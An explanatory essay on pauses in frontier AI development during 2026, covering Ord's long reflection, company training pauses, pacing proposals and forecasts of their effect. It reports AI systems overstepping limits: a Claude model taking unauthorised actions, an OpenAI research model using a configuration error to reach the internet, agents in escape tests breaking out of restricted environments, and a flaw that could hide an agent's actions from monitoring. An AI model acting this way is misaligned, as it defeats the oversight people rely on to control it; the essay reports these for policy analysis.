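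A company's promise to stop later lasts only as long as the company is willing to keep it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic weakened its own safety pledge in the first half of 2026. A company can also cite its readiness to stop later as a reason not to stop now. A law would be harder to change, but officials could use it against companies they disliked. The Next Web also reports that, in the same months, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and the White House shut down a model the company had released. Governments can evidently stop a release, so the rules about when they may do so matter as much as the ability. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking a model, which would make arbitrary decisions easier to challenge.

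Preparing to stop probably closes off the fewest choices of any of these measures. People can still either continue or pause, and they can abandon the preparations with little loss if the danger turns out to be small.

### The long reflection

Ord proposes in *The Precipice* that humanity should first bring existential risk down to a low level and keep it there. People could then take time for a "long reflection" on what kind of future to aim for, while ordinary life went on. They could do new things before settling every question, but they should be confident of the general direction before taking any step that might lock in much of the future, such as redesigning human biology.

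Ord's plan would keep almost every long-run choice open, but it could take a very long time, during which people would die of diseases that faster progress might have cured. Hanson's objection to a central power applies here too, because some authority would have to decide which steps counted as irreversible and when the reflection was over. A ruling group could block any reform that threatened it by calling the reform irreversible. The order of Ord's two stages makes this worse, because the institutions that make humanity safe may have fixed humanity's future before the reflection begins.

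Early action could be limited to one decision at a time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest requiring wide international approval for missions to settle other star systems. Restrictions on claiming resources in space could begin only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. A ban on settling the stars would sacrifice almost nothing today because nobody can do it, and it would leave time to decide who should own them. But it might be impossible to stop a country that broke the agreement, since nothing could overtake probes travelling close to the speed of light. An equivalent rule for AI would let companies sell many kinds of system but forbid those that might take control of armies or build their own successors.

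### What paused in 2026

All of this assumes that the leading developers can stop when they need to. Two of them tried stopping on a small scale in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and several other pauses followed or became known.

| Company | What it paused | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks | Reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old work |
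| OpenAI, from September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Tests of its defences, followed by repairs |
| Anthropic, from November | The initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic's own judgement that security is good enough |

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's summer pause followed two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. But Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither is stopping".

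OpenAI paused model training in September because a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Some succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, so the pause taught the company something useful. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, staff repaired the flaws, tightened the monitoring and restarted training on 1 October.

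The problem was that OpenAI itself decided when the pause was over. It disclosed the restart only on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this.

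Anthropic's November delay was different because no incident prompted it. Amodei says the company wanted better protection against theft and better alignment before training its next model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to working on security and safety, and that more than 100 other employees were doing the same. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied in January.

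Nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains. It points out that the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before selling its shares to the public. But the disclosure makes the delay more believable, because lying to investors is illegal. Tech Trenches accepts that something was delayed.

### From pausing to pacing

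The companies prefer the word "pacing". Employees of AI companies had used it in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Axios reports the leading companies also signed. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but added that there was no formal agreement to slow down in AI.

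In September Amodei published an essay with three proposals. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly as much access as employees, governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first and has begun working with such evaluators, as has OpenAI. But thezvi says neither has given them the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

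Donald Trump refused to slow AI down, but his government agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In September, he and leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord recommends steps similar to his plan for outside evaluators.

That second essay, published on 30 November, proposes a law that would require companies to assess the risks before training a new model, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators. Government could block dangerous models, and companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, which would rely on an agreement among developers. Diario TI notes that OpenAI doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen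 to a company that cheated. Yet OpenAI's own experience shows why checking matters. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

### Whether the leading developers can still stop

The pauses are good evidence that a leading company can halt expensive work for a few weeks and survive. Anthropic had also held back a finished model, Mythos, from February to June. The company raised $81.3 billion from investors in November after warning them that safety measures could slow it down. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning Amodei announced the delay, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

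Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model to estimate that delaying one training run by six weeks postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because researchers carry on with everything else. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable.

| Waiting period before a new model can improve its successors | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
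|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and they assume the waiting period applies for as long as progress is rapid. Lifland thinks the figure for the six-week delay is slightly too low. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that what a company stops matters more than how long it stops. Short pauses also have some value as practice, which was Christiano's reason for slowing down now.

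None of this tests a stop that lasts for years. The companies chose when to pause and when to resume, none of them gave up its competitive position, and the pauses did not bind Chinese developers. Amodei calls a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes that companies can build it safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed.

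The events of 2026 can't show which of them is right about feasibility, because the American government did not try to negotiate a halt. A hotline lets one government tell another that something has gone wrong. To agree on a halt, each would also need a way to confirm that the other's data centres had stopped training. The public still depends on OpenAI and Anthropic to say when they have stopped training.
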